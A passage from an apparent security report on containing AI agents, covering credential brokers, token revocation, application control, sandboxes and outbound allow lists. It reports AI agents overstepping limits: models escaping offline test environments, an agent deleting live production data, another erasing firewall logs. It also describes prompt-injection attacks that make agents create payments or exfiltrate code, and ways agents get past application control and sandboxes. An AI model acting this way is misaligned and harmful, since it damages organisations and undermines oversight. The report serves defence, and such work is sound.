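Short-lived tokens help most when somebody finds an old copy. More than 64 per cent of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. A 15-minute token in the same files would have expired before most people could find it.

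But the risk falls by less than a factor of 35,040, the number of 15-minute tokens an agent running all year would use. A thief who copies a fresh token and exports ten records a second can take 9,000 records before it expires. A thief who can still read the agent's memory can also copy each new token, and so always have a valid one.

An organisation has to protect the credential that renews an access token, whether that is a refresh token or the key the agent uses to prove its identity, at least as carefully as a permanent password. The Google Workspace skill printed a refresh token alongside the access token, so a thief could have obtained new access tokens after the first expired.

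Ganesan proposes a form of the device binding described earlier. The agent's private key would stay in secure hardware, and a service would accept an access token only from a caller that could prove it had the key. Malicious software on the same computer could still get the hardware to sign a request. The design would refuse programs it had not launched, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems cannot prove which program is requesting a signature. The proposal has no measurements or full implementation.

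### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker attaches credentials to approved requests outside the model's view. In Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, the agent receives a narrow permission to take certain actions, which it cannot export, in place of a key. In the invoice task, a broker could work like this:

1. The model returns a tool call that names the accounting connection and gives the supplier, invoice number and amount. The call contains no credential.
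2. The agent's software sends the request to the broker, which runs as a separate process that the agent cannot read or change.
3. The broker identifies the agent and confirms that it may use this connection. It can also apply rules to the request itself, which a later section covers.
4. The broker retrieves the credential from a vault, or obtains a short-lived token, and adds it to the request. It sends the request only to the accounting system's registered address.
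5. The accounting system checks the credential and creates the payment entry.
6. The broker removes any login details from the response and records which agent used which connection, without recording the credential.
7. The agent's software passes the cleaned result to the model.

The registered address in step 4 matters because hostile text might tell the agent to send its request to an attacker's website. A broker that attached the credential to any request would then send it to the attacker.

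Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested the company's own broker in September 2026, and it passed all 16 security checks. Code in the agent's environment made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers did not find the credential in the environment variables, the usual credential files or the request the code had prepared. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none received the credential.

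The test supports the basic design, but it was small and run by people with an interest in the result. It did not cover redirects, where an approved website forwards a request elsewhere, or a registered website that an attacker had taken over. One connection failed because the broker put the key in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, but a developer under pressure might work around such a failure by giving the agent the key directly.

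An organisation that uses a broker has to trust the broker's code, the computer it runs on, the vault behind it and the administrators who register connections. It also has to trust each destination, which receives the real credential and could include it in a response. Because a broker may hold keys for many agents, it is a more valuable target than any one of them. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which in June 2024 detected unauthorised access to the secrets of applications it hosted and advised users to replace them.

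The broker also has to check which program is sending each request. In *Caging the Agents*, each agent's container sends its requests to a broker on the same machine. If any program on that machine could use that connection, a malicious package could make authenticated requests without access to a key.

### What a broker cannot prevent

Suppose a contractor's email contains an instruction to create a second payment entry, and the invoice agent's model follows it. The broker attaches the credential because the request comes from the right agent and uses a connection that agent is allowed to use. The accounting system then creates the entry, even though the attacker never learned the credential.

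The broker still limits the damage. If it is well isolated, an attacker who controls only the agent cannot copy the key to another computer or continue after the organisation stops the agent. Every request the attacker makes has to go through the broker, where the organisation can record and stop it. In the Salesloft Drift thefts described earlier, the intruder could use the stolen tokens without going through the chat agent.

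Kenney and colleagues scored several threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connection with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are their judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because hiding a key does not change its permissions.

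Misuse of an agent's access can also lead to credential theft. If the agent's connection allows it to create API keys, hostile text could direct it to create one, and the broker would pass the new key to the model in the service's response, even though it had protected the original secret. An agent that reads email may also find one-time passwords and login links that the broker has never handled. Administrators should therefore withhold permission to create credentials and keep login messages out of mailboxes that agents read.

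### Replacing secrets

Rotation means replacing a secret on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Staff create a new secret, give it to every program that needs it, check that those programs work and then revoke the old one. Any program they miss then stops working, which gives busy teams a reason to delay rotation.

A key is harder to replace when copies of it are scattered. GitGuardian analysed data that a malicious software package had collected from 6,943 computers that had installed it in a 2025 attack. On average, each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Automated build servers made up 59 per cent of the computers, so the average may not apply to an ordinary office. With a broker or vault, staff can replace the key in one place, although a vault's users may keep using the old key until they request the new one.

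Deleting a leaked key from a file does not revoke it, because only the service that accepts the key can make it stop working. When Chen and colleagues reported the keys they had found, many developers removed them from their code, but the keys remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the projects.

### Retiring or stopping an agent

If an agent may be compromised, staff should first block it at the broker, which stops its next brokered request. They should then disable its identity so that it cannot obtain new tokens, and they should also end its sessions and revoke its refresh tokens. They should replace any long-lived secret the agent could read, even if nobody has seen it used, because the logs may not show that it was copied.

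Tokens already issued are harder to revoke. A service often accepts an access token after checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if the organisation has disabled the agent. The OpenID Foundation recommends revocation lists or introspection, in which the service checks with the issuer that a token is still valid. Introspection adds a step to each request, and if the issuer is offline, the service has to either refuse the request or accept a token that may have been revoked. An organisation might reasonably require introspection for payments but let a 15-minute read-only token expire.

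Sub-agents can extend the delay. Suppose an agent receives a 15-minute token at 10:00 and passes part of its work to a sub-agent at 10:10. If the sub-agent gets its own 15-minute token, that token lasts until 10:25. If staff disable the first agent at 10:12, the sub-agent would still have access for another 13 minutes. Ganesan's design requires a sub-agent's authority to expire no later than its parent's, which here would be 10:15. To stop both agents at 10:12, the organisation needs a record of which token each sub-agent's token came from, and services that check whether a token has been revoked.

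Revoking credentials when an agent is retired is less urgent but easier to forget. The OpenID Foundation warns that an agent may still have refresh tokens and background permissions after its task is complete. The register that the ISM requires lists each agent's accounts and credentials, so staff can use it as a checklist when revoking them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, which could reveal an agent that staff thought had been retired.

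In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, Mallah (2026) proposes that permissions expire unless someone renews them. Agents that an organisation has forgotten would then eventually lose their access. Mallah also wants users to be able to stop an agent, revoke all its credentials and review its actions from one place. This is difficult when the credentials come from a dozen services with separate controls, and much easier when every request goes through one broker.

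The OpenID Foundation lists it as an unresolved question whether an updated agent should keep its identity or receive a new one. A minor software patch hardly justifies a new identity, but a different model or a new set of tools can change what the agent does with the same access. After a change of that kind, an organisation could revoke the old credentials and approve the agent as if it were new.

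## What does application control stop when an agent can run commands?

Application control stops an agent from starting a program file that the organisation has not approved. It is much less reliable against code the agent writes itself, because an approved interpreter such as Python runs that code, and many interpreters do not check it against the organisation's rules. Application control also does not limit what an agent does with an approved program.

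A credential broker keeps keys away from the programs an agent starts, but a separate control is needed to limit which programs the agent can start. That control matters most for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

### How application control decides

Before a program starts or loads a library, the operating system or a security product checks whether a rule approves the file, and blocks it if none does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2025) describes three suitable kinds of rule.

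| Rule | Approves a file if | After a software update | Weakness with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Its contents match a recorded value | Needs a new rule | Every program the agent compiles needs its own approval |
| Publisher certificate | An approved publisher signed it and the product name matches | Usually still works | Also covers features the publisher adds later, such as a built-in agent |
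| Path | It is in an approved folder | Still works | An agent that can write to the folder can approve its own code |

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so a hash rule approves only one version of a file. A publisher rule relies on the digital signature that a software company adds to its files. ASD asks for publisher rules to name both the publisher and the product, because a rule that named only Microsoft would approve everything Microsoft signs.

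Path rules approve programs by their location, so the protection they give depends on who can save files there. The Australian Signals Directorate's sample rules for AppLocker, a Windows tool, approve the main Windows and program folders but exclude subfolders such as `Temp`, where ordinary users can often save files.

ASD rejects rules based on file or package names, because anyone can change a name. It also says that a portal of approved software, a download filter or an online reputation check does not count as application control. A reputation service would have no record of a program an agent had just compiled.

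The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to approve files based on business need instead of approving whatever is already on the computer. Approving everything on a developer's laptop could include forgotten interpreters and tools that have accumulated over years, and an agent could use any of them.

### What each maturity level requires

The Australian Signals Directorate widens the requirements at each level of the Essential Eight.

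| | Level One | Level Two | Level Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Workstations | Also internet-facing servers | Also all other servers |
| Locations | User profiles and temporary folders | All folders | All folders |
| File types | Programs, libraries, scripts, installers, compiled HTML, HTML applications and control panel applets | Same | Also drivers |
| Microsoft blocklists | None | Recommended application blocklist | Also vulnerable driver blocklist |
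| Logging | None required | Log allowed and blocked files centrally; analyse logs from internet-facing servers | Also analyse logs from workstations and other servers |
| Rule review | None required | At least once a year | At least once a year |

At Level One, an agent could save a program in a folder outside the user's profile and run it from there. Level Two prevents this on workstations, but the requirement doesn't cover an agent on an internal server that builds and tests software until Level Three.

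A Level Two organisation must record blocked files on workstations, but it does not have to analyse those records. An agent could try twenty unapproved programs and leave evidence that nobody reads. An organisation that runs coding agents should therefore adopt the Level Three requirement to analyse workstation logs before it moves to Level Three.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control*, a template for government systems built on its cloud blueprint, also goes beyond Level Two by including drivers and both Microsoft blocklists on workstations. It combines hash, publisher and path rules there, but leaves organisations to work out their own server rules.

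### A coding agent on a Level Two workstation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a billing program prints the wrong dates. The agent runs commands under the developer's ordinary account on a Windows laptop that meets Level Two. The organisation has approved the editor, the agent, PowerShell, Python and Git.

| What the agent does | Likely result | Does it depend on the interpreter? |
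|---|---|---|
| Starts a downloaded program that nobody has approved | Blocked | No |
| Runs a script it has written | PowerShell restricts it; Python normally runs it | Yes |
| Passes code directly to an interpreter | PowerShell restricts it; Python normally runs it | Yes |
| Installs a new package and uses it | Unapproved compiled files fail; Python code normally runs | Partly |
| Uses an approved program for an unwanted purpose | Runs | No |

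The agent first downloads a tool for searching log files. Windows blocks the tool from running because no rule approves it. Renaming the file makes no difference, because hash and publisher rules do not rely on its name. Windows would also block malware that a hostile web page had led the agent to download, so application control removes a common method of attack even when the model does not recognize it.

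But the agent can write a Python script that does the same job as a blocked program. Python opens the script as a text file, so Windows treats this as an approved program reading data. An attacker can use the same method by putting the script's text on a web page instead of a link to a program. Rewriting a blocked tool takes a human attacker time, but a coding agent may do it in minutes.

PowerShell checks whether an application control policy is in force and, if one is, runs unapproved scripts in Constrained Language Mode. This mode blocks many of the direct calls to Windows functions that malware relies on. It still permits ordinary commands, including those that delete files, so a restricted script could destroy the developer's work. The Essential Eight does not explicitly require this mode until Level Three.

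As written, Level Two covers the Python script too, because the requirement restricts "scripts" without exempting any language. The ISM's examples of script files include PowerShell and Windows command prompt scripts, but not Python scripts. An assessor who tested only those examples could pass a laptop on which an agent's Python scripts run freely.

The agent can also put a few lines of code in the command that starts Python, without saving a file. Application control then has only Python itself to check. Level Two requires organisations to log the commands that start programs, so the code may appear in the log. If the agent instead feeds the code to Python after Python has started, the log may show only that Python ran.

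Microsoft's application blocklist mainly covers Microsoft programs that attackers can use to get around application control rules. It does not include Python, so it does not close this gap.

Next, the agent installs a package for handling dates. Windows can block any compiled libraries in the package because Level Two covers libraries as well as programs, but a package containing only Python code will normally work. Because the rules are based mostly on a package's format rather than its danger, they might block a respected mathematics package with unsigned libraries and allow a malicious one written entirely in Python.

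Finally, the agent uses Git to copy the billing program to a public website. The organisation approved Git for sharing code, and application control has no rule about where the code may go. Limits on files and network addresses, or a check on the command, could prevent this.

### Taking interpreters away

An organisation can avoid much of the interpreter problem by not giving the agent access to an interpreter. The invoice agent described earlier wrote a short Python script to compare two amounts. A fixed comparison tool could do this instead, and strict application control could then block almost any other code the agent tried to run. This doesn't work for a coding agent, which has to run new code as part of its job.

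The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing ordinary users from running five Windows script engines, including PowerShell and the command prompt. This control, ISM-1491, is not part of the Essential Eight and has applied only to human users since September 2026.

Since the change, the control no longer covers an agent that has its own identity, even though the ISM now recommends giving agents one. It still applies to developers without administrative rights and to agents that use their logins, so neither should be able to run PowerShell. Organisations should extend the control to any agent that does not need the engines it lists, and add Python and similar interpreters to the list.

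Under ASD's ISM-0846, users still may not bypass application control except through a local administrator account or a break glass account, which is kept for emergencies. The rule covers agents, so an organisation that follows the ISM cannot exempt an agent just because application control keeps interrupting its work.

### What operating systems support

Windows includes AppLocker and its successor, Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), which Microsoft now calls App Control for Business. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that WDAC can use the computer's virtualisation features to protect itself from attackers who have administrative rights. This protection is useful if an agent has or obtains those rights.

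AppLocker can block batch files, the simple scripts that the Windows command prompt runs. WDAC does not check batch files, but it does check any program they start. WDAC also cannot force Python to block a script, and a standard installation of Python does not check whether Windows policy allows the script to run.

On Linux, ASD recommends fapolicyd, which can approve files by path, hash or type, or approve those installed by the system's package manager. It can also check files when a program opens them, so it can stop Python from reading an unapproved script. It cannot check code that the agent puts in the command itself.

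Interpreters can close the remaining gap by checking the policy themselves. Since 2025, the Linux kernel has provided a way for them to check whether a script may run, and a setting for refusing code given directly. These features work only if an interpreter uses them. Python has also had hooks since 2019 that let an organisation add its own checks, but this requires maintaining a customised version of Python.

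ASD's implementation guidance has no section on macOS, so organisations whose developers use Macs have to find a suitable product themselves. On any system, organisations can test each approved interpreter by running a harmless, unapproved script once as a file and once as code in a command. They should repeat the test after major updates, because support for application control can change between versions.

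ASD already has rules for Microsoft Office, another approved program that runs code written by strangers. At Level Two, Office may not start other programs, create program files or insert code into other running programs. At Level Three, a macro may run only if it runs in a sandbox, comes from a protected folder or has a trusted publisher's signature. Somebody must check the macro for malicious code before signing it or placing it in that folder.

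The Essential Eight has no equivalent rules for code that an agent writes. The Level Two rules would not transfer well, because a coding agent needs to start other programs to test its work. The Level Three choice between a signature and a sandbox is more useful. An organisation could sign the scripts that an agent will use repeatedly, once a person has reviewed them, and run everything else in a sandbox.

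### Approving the agent, its extensions and its tools

An agent is also an application, so an organisation can decide which agents its staff may run. This works well for an agent that comes as a signed program. Some command-line agents come as JavaScript packages that run in Node, a JavaScript interpreter. Such an agent cannot start on a finance officer's laptop that doesn't have Node. On a developer's laptop, Node is already approved, and application control may check only Node, not the package it runs.

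Browser and editor extensions cause a similar difficulty because they usually run inside an approved program. A rule for the browser therefore does not determine whether an AI extension may read every page the user opens. The Australian Signals Directorate wants extensions restricted to an approved list, but this control, ISM-1235, is outside the Essential Eight. Administrators can enforce the list through settings in Chrome, Edge and the code editor Visual Studio Code.

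A local MCP server, which runs on the user's own computer, is often also a Node or Python package. The agent's settings may contain a command that downloads and starts the package. If the settings don't specify a version, the command may download unreviewed code the next time it runs. A list of approved package names would not prevent this, because an attacker who takes over a package can keep its name.

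It is safer to review one version of the server, store it in a folder that neither the developer nor the agent can change, and have the agent start that copy. The settings file needs the same protection, or the agent could add another server. An agent that can run Python freely could still run a server's code from a different folder, so this works best for agents that cannot run their own commands.

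In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate added a control for pinning, which means fixing each component that a program depends on to an approved version. Pinning would have helped against the Nx attack, because a project pinned to an earlier version would not have fetched the malicious versions automatically. The directorate's *Software development fundamentals* says organisations should also scan and test components, and verify each one by its signature or hash, before admitting them to their main store of software. An agent that can install packages only from that store would then install only packages that somebody has already checked.

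Pinned versions also need maintenance. At Level Two, organisations have a month to patch most ordinary applications, so an agent pinned in January may be missing a required fix by March. Someone has to review each new version and update the pin. Even then, the agent's behaviour may change when the provider updates the model, which runs elsewhere.

### When the agent runs in a provider's cloud

Some coding agents run on the provider's computers. The developer describes a task in a browser, and the agent copies the project, runs commands and returns its changes. The customer's application control does not cover any of those commands. It can block a desktop program used to contact the agent, but usually not the agent's website, which opens in an approved browser.

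The customer also cannot keep the software at a chosen version or inspect what ran, unless the provider allows it. Chris Horlyck of ASD told iTnews that the Essential Eight was designed for an organisation's on-site computers and does not apply neatly to hosted services. A customer should ask how the provider restricts the programs its agents can run, and limit which projects the agent can copy.

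Application control applies again when the developer downloads the agent's work and runs it. A newly compiled program would then need approval, while a new Python script would probably run. The organisation should review the agent's changes before they reach a laptop that holds valuable files or credentials.

### Whether prevention should come first

Companies that sell application control argue that it should be the first defence against agents. Airlock Digital's *Agentic AI Security Begins with Prevention* argues that monitoring tools often assess an action only after it has begun, whereas application control blocks unapproved code before it runs. Application control also works without anyone predicting why an agent would run a program. Airlock Digital has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is sound for the files that the rules can check.

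The company's main example, the Hugging Face incident, is weaker support. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, so the models needed some freedom to write and run code. A strict allow list might have prevented both the escape and the test.

Airlock Digital also cites the joint guidance's recommendation of tool allow lists to support its case, although such lists are no substitute for application control. The company concedes that an approved agent may still misuse legitimate tools, and says that neither application control nor checks on an agent's behaviour are enough on their own.

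*Updating the Essential Eight for the age of artificial intelligence* (Haber, 2026) proposes extending application control to the interfaces an agent can call and the workflows it can start. Haber is an adviser at BeyondTrust, a security vendor with a commercial interest in wider controls. These limits are worth having, but they need different software, because a rule about program files does not apply to most requests to an online service. If an organisation called all these limits application control, it could believe it had met the Essential Eight requirement without restricting which programs can run.

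Neither company offers measurements. Airlock Digital says the agents it tested would "exhaust every avenue" to reach a goal, but it doesn't publish its figures or methods. Neither it nor Haber cites an independent test of how many harmful agent actions application control prevents. Such a test could give the same agent ordinary tasks and attacks with the rules on and off, then repeat both with interpreters that enforce the policy. It should also measure how much legitimate work the rules block, because that may determine whether an organisation keeps them on.

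Application control disrupts developers more than most staff. Each time they change and rebuild a compiled program, they create a file with a new hash and usually no signature, which Level Two rules would block. Microsoft's application blocklist can also disrupt their work because it includes MSBuild, which many Windows developers use to build their programs. Microsoft advises allowing MSBuild on computers where developers need it.

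| Way to let developers run new code | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Approve each build by its hash | Too slow for someone who rebuilds a program many times a day |
| Approve the folder that holds new builds | An agent under the developer's account can run anything it saves there |
| Sign each build automatically | The signature shows where the file came from, not that anyone reviewed it |
| Run new code on a separate computer or in a sandbox | Takes time to set up, and protection depends on the sandbox's limits |

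The last option is usually the best for coding agents, because it lets them create code freely while the developer's laptop keeps its strict rules. Approving a folder is easier, and the Essential Eight permits documented exceptions, but the exception would cover the folder where the agent saves new programs.

Evidence about how hard organisations find application control is indirect. According to IDM, the Level Two changes that preceded the fall in government scores included stricter application control rules. But the most difficult strategy was multi-factor authentication, with only 34 per cent of entities at Level Two in 2024–25. These figures do not separate developers' computers from others. The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* criticises the whole maturity model as inflexible and instead judges how effective the controls are against the risk.

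ASD Essentials similarly expects organisations to back their ratings with evidence such as independent tests, iTnews reports. An assessor could then ask an organisation to show what happens when its coding agent runs an unapproved script, whatever language the script is in. However, the new framework puts login services and internet-facing network equipment ahead of staff laptops, so organisations that follow its order may secure their developers' computers late.

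## How do sandboxes and network limits contain an agent?

A sandbox limits which files an agent's programs can read or change and which network addresses they can contact, regardless of what the model outputs. It can keep a hijacked agent from reaching a developer's keys or the payroll server. The agent can still misuse the files and services its task requires, and it can send data out through any permitted service that accepts it.

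Application control determines only whether a program may start. The approved copy of Git in the previous section could still send the billing program to a public website or read any other project that the developer's account can open. The developer needs Git, so the organisation has to limit what Git can reach when the agent runs it.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Organisations can choose from three main kinds of boundary, which differ mostly in how they treat the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network.

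The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary process (a running program). The agent's software sets rules before it starts a command, and the operating system refuses any request that breaks them. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt, and coding agents on Linux often use a tool called bubblewrap.

A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network. Those programs cannot access a folder on the host, the computer that runs the container, unless someone shares it. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical machine's resources among the virtual machines.

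| Boundary | What the agent has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | A set of limits | The kernel, installed programs and any files the rules allow |
| Container | Its own files, process list and network settings | The kernel and any folders that someone connects |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and everything above it | The physical hardware, the hypervisor and any folders that someone connects |

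Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel, according to a one-sentence summary in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 responses to CAISI's request for comment. The reasoning is sound because a flaw in a shared kernel can expose the host and every other container on it, while an attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

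The difference matters most when agents for several customers or departments run on one computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. But Wallsten and Lam warn that requiring one architecture in a standard favours the companies that already use it. NIST could avoid this by stating how much separation a system needs and letting suppliers show how they achieve it.

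An organisation should limit the data and credentials it puts inside a sandbox, even when the boundary is strong. An agent in a virtual machine with a production password and an open internet connection could do more damage than one in a tightly restricted process with neither. Boundaries of all three kinds have also failed, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of test environments meant to keep them offline.

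### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use operating system restrictions when they run commands on a developer's computer. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes temporary directories |
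| What can commands read? | Most of the computer, including credential files | Files outside the workspace as well as in it, unless a rule blocks them |
| Which addresses can commands contact? | None until someone approves a domain | None; network access is off |
| What do child processes inherit? | The same limits | The same limits |
| Does it work directly on Windows? | No; it needs WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows | Yes |

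A sandbox's file and network limits also apply to child processes, which are programs started by another program. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. If the agent runs a test suite that starts Python, and Python starts Git, the limits apply to all three. A script that the model has just written is subject to the same limits as any other program, which closes much of the gap that application control leaves around interpreters.

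Broad read access is a serious weakness for developers who keep keys in ordinary files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so someone has to name each file or turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working directory. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows that Codex needs an added rule to deny reads of the rest of the computer. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy that handles the command's network connections then replaces the placeholder with the credential, much like the brokers described earlier.

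Neither sandbox covers everything the agent can do. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside its command sandbox, as do MCP servers on the same computer. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a key file therefore does not stop the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. OpenAI says that connectors, MCP servers and browser tools also have their own controls.

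Anthropic advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for unattended work. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts its file tools and local MCP servers behind the same boundary as its commands. The isolated agent still sends what it reads, including any confidential files, to the company that hosts the model.

Both companies also offer cloud versions. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network to install the project's dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. Secrets are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines with a default network allow list, and a separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine.

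### When a task needs more access

Codex asks the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. The user can also hand eligible requests to a reviewing agent. Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, where neither the file nor the network limits apply.

If a developer has told Claude Code that it may always run a certain program, the same rule lets it retry that program outside the sandbox without a prompt. An organisation can prevent this with a strict mode that disables unsandboxed retries. The organisation also has to review the list of excluded programs, which run outside the sandbox from the start.

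Exceptions tend to accumulate, because a developer who approves a domain and selects "don't ask again" adds it to the list for later sessions. In Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted outbound connections unless the developer also turns on the feature that enforces domain rules. A developer who turns on access to download one package could therefore let commands connect to any site.

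Some exceptions create a risk after the command has finished. OpenAI warns that another program or user, not bound by the original limits, may run a file the agent has changed. Both products therefore prevent commands from changing certain settings files, but they can't protect every script in a project the agent is supposed to edit. Developers should review those scripts before running them with their own access.

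### Fewer interruptions, and the unmeasured cost

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. This is the main published figure on convenience, but Anthropic did not say how many people or tasks it covered, how long the company measured them or how it counted prompts.

A sandbox plausibly reduces approval requests, because the agent can run harmless commands freely inside it and ask only when it needs to cross the boundary. OpenAI says its sandbox makes users less likely to tire of approval requests, but gives no figure.

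Fewer prompts do not mean that the agent caused less harm or completed more work, and Anthropic gave no figure for task success. Its documentation suggests that the sandbox hinders some tasks, because Docker, many database tools and some ways of using Git fail inside it. A useful trial would give the same tasks to agents with and without a sandbox, and count completed tasks, prompts and requests to run commands outside the sandbox.

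Anthropic's claims have also become more cautious. The 2025 announcement said that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", while its current documentation says sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". The second description is safer to rely on, because a hijacked agent can still damage any file it is allowed to edit and send data to any address it is allowed to contact.

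### How an outbound allow list works

File and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read a private key can send it to a stranger unless its network access is limited. Without file limits, the agent may be able to change other software or settings and gain network access that way.

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct internet connection and must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested domain against an allow list. If the agent follows instructions on a hostile web page and tries to send a file to a domain that isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection or asks the user to approve it. A program that ignores the proxy usually cannot connect.

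The list should cover internal addresses as well as internet ones. Codex blocks local and private network addresses by default. Claude Code's proxy blocks approved names that lead only to the developer's own machine, but allows ones that lead to other computers on the organisation's network. An administrator who approves every name under the company's domain may therefore let the agent reach systems it has no reason to use.

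OpenAI says it does not run Codex internally with open-ended network access. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is reasonable for developers, whose needs change often. For an unattended agent, the policy should block unfamiliar domains instead, because nobody is there to approve them.

The main weakness of any list of approved destinations is that most of them can receive data as well as supply it. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. The developer's project and an attacker's project may both be on that site, and a rule that allows the domain allows access to both. Claude Code's proxy also does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, so it cannot distinguish a normal upload from a stolen file.

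### A repository, a registry and an email service

Suppose the agent has to fix the dates in the billing program, install a date-handling package, and email the developer when the tests pass. It needs to reach a code repository, a package registry and an email service, so the simplest policy would approve their domains.

| Service | What the agent must be able to do | What else domain access could permit | Narrower rule |
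|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read the billing project and save changes to one branch | Copy the code to someone else's project | Allow one project and one branch |
| Package registry | Download approved packages | Download malicious packages, or publish one if the agent has the credentials | Use an internal store that only supplies reviewed packages |
| Email service | Send a short result to one developer | Send any readable file to anyone | Use a fixed tool with one recipient and no attachments |

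A branch is a separate line of changes that developers can review before adding it to the main program. Anthropic's cloud service enforces the repository rule with a proxy. Git inside the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks each request, including whether it changes the configured branch, then adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub. If the project is public, anyone can still read what the agent puts in that branch.

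The agent would need permission to download from the registry, the internal store of checked packages described earlier, but not to publish to it. Requests for packages would then also stay within the organisation.

Email needs the most care because its purpose is to send data to other people. An email connector is often an MCP server, so the domain list for commands may not cover it. The connector should fix the recipient and restrict the content, for example to the branch name and "tests passed" or "tests failed". If the connector accepts free text, a hijacked agent could still put confidential information in the message, though only the developer would receive it.

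The organisation could also give the agent no network access while it works. Ordinary software would first copy the project and install the packages, much as Codex's cloud setup phase does. After the agent finished, separate software would save its changes to the branch and send the email. This is much safer than leaving three services open throughout, but the agent could not fetch another package if it needed one.

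The setup phase needs protection too. In Codex's cloud, setup has access to both the network and secrets, so a malicious package like the compromised versions of Nx could steal them before the agent starts. Pinning package versions reduces this risk, and organisations should also keep unnecessary secrets out of setup.

### Separating development, test and production

Organisations usually build software in a development environment, try it in a test environment and then install it in production, where it handles real work. Separating these environments means that an agent in development has no network route to the production database and no credential that works there. Without this separation, an agent can delete live data, as Replit's did.

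OpenAI's Codex can label its log records as coming from development, staging (a test environment) or production. These labels help investigators sort records, but they don't prevent a development agent from changing a production system.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. In the invoice example, the organisation could test the agent with invented suppliers and an accounting system that cannot make payments. A copy of the real supplier records would make the test more realistic, but would expose bank details to an untested agent.

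Code that an agent writes in development may reach production. A person should review it, and a deployment system with its own credentials should install it, so the agent never needs production access. Separating development from production cannot protect against a harmful change that passes review, because the approved code runs with whatever access it has in production.

### Logs the agent cannot change

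An agent that can edit its own logs can remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack, as in the earlier example of the agent that deleted firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

A separate program can collect the records and send them to a central server that the agent cannot reach. That program's credential should let it add records but not change or delete them. If the agent wiped its own computer, the organisation would still have every record the server had already received.

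Codex can send records of prompts, approval decisions and tool results to an outside server, but this feature is off by default. The records hide the text of user prompts unless an administrator includes it. Hiding the text protects confidential information but makes it harder to compare what the user requested with what the agent did.

These records come from the agent's own software, so they may be incomplete if someone tampers with it. Codex also sends them in batches, so the latest events may not have been sent when the computer fails. The organisation should therefore keep separate logs from the network proxy and from services such as the code repository. If the proxy recorded an upload that is missing from the agent's log, staff have a reason to investigate.

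### Checking that the environment is isolated

An agent can run without a sandbox even when its sandbox setting is on. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a missing component prevents its sandbox from starting. An administrator can make the program refuse to start instead. OpenAI says that on Linux, Codex displays a warning if it cannot find the usual sandbox tool or set up the isolation it needs.

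A sandbox test has to run commands the same way the agent does. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a harmless file outside the permitted folders. Typing the command directly into Claude Code may give a misleading result, because commands that people type usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs a chosen program under its sandbox, and on macOS it can also list the actions the sandbox blocked.

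An organisation could run a short set of harmless checks before giving the agent real data:

- Try to create a file outside the workspace.
- Try to read a fake credential placed where real ones are usually kept.
- Try to contact an address that is not on the allow list.
- Try to reach a test record in the production network.
- Try to change a log entry.

All five should fail. Staff should repeat the file and network checks through the agent's built-in tools and MCP servers, because the command sandbox may not cover them. They should also check that a permitted command succeeds, because a fault in the test could make everything fail.

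Software updates can change what a sandbox allows. Before Claude Code version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox even if a developer had disabled them in their own settings. An organisation should therefore repeat its checks after updates and whenever someone adds a tool, folder or approved domain.

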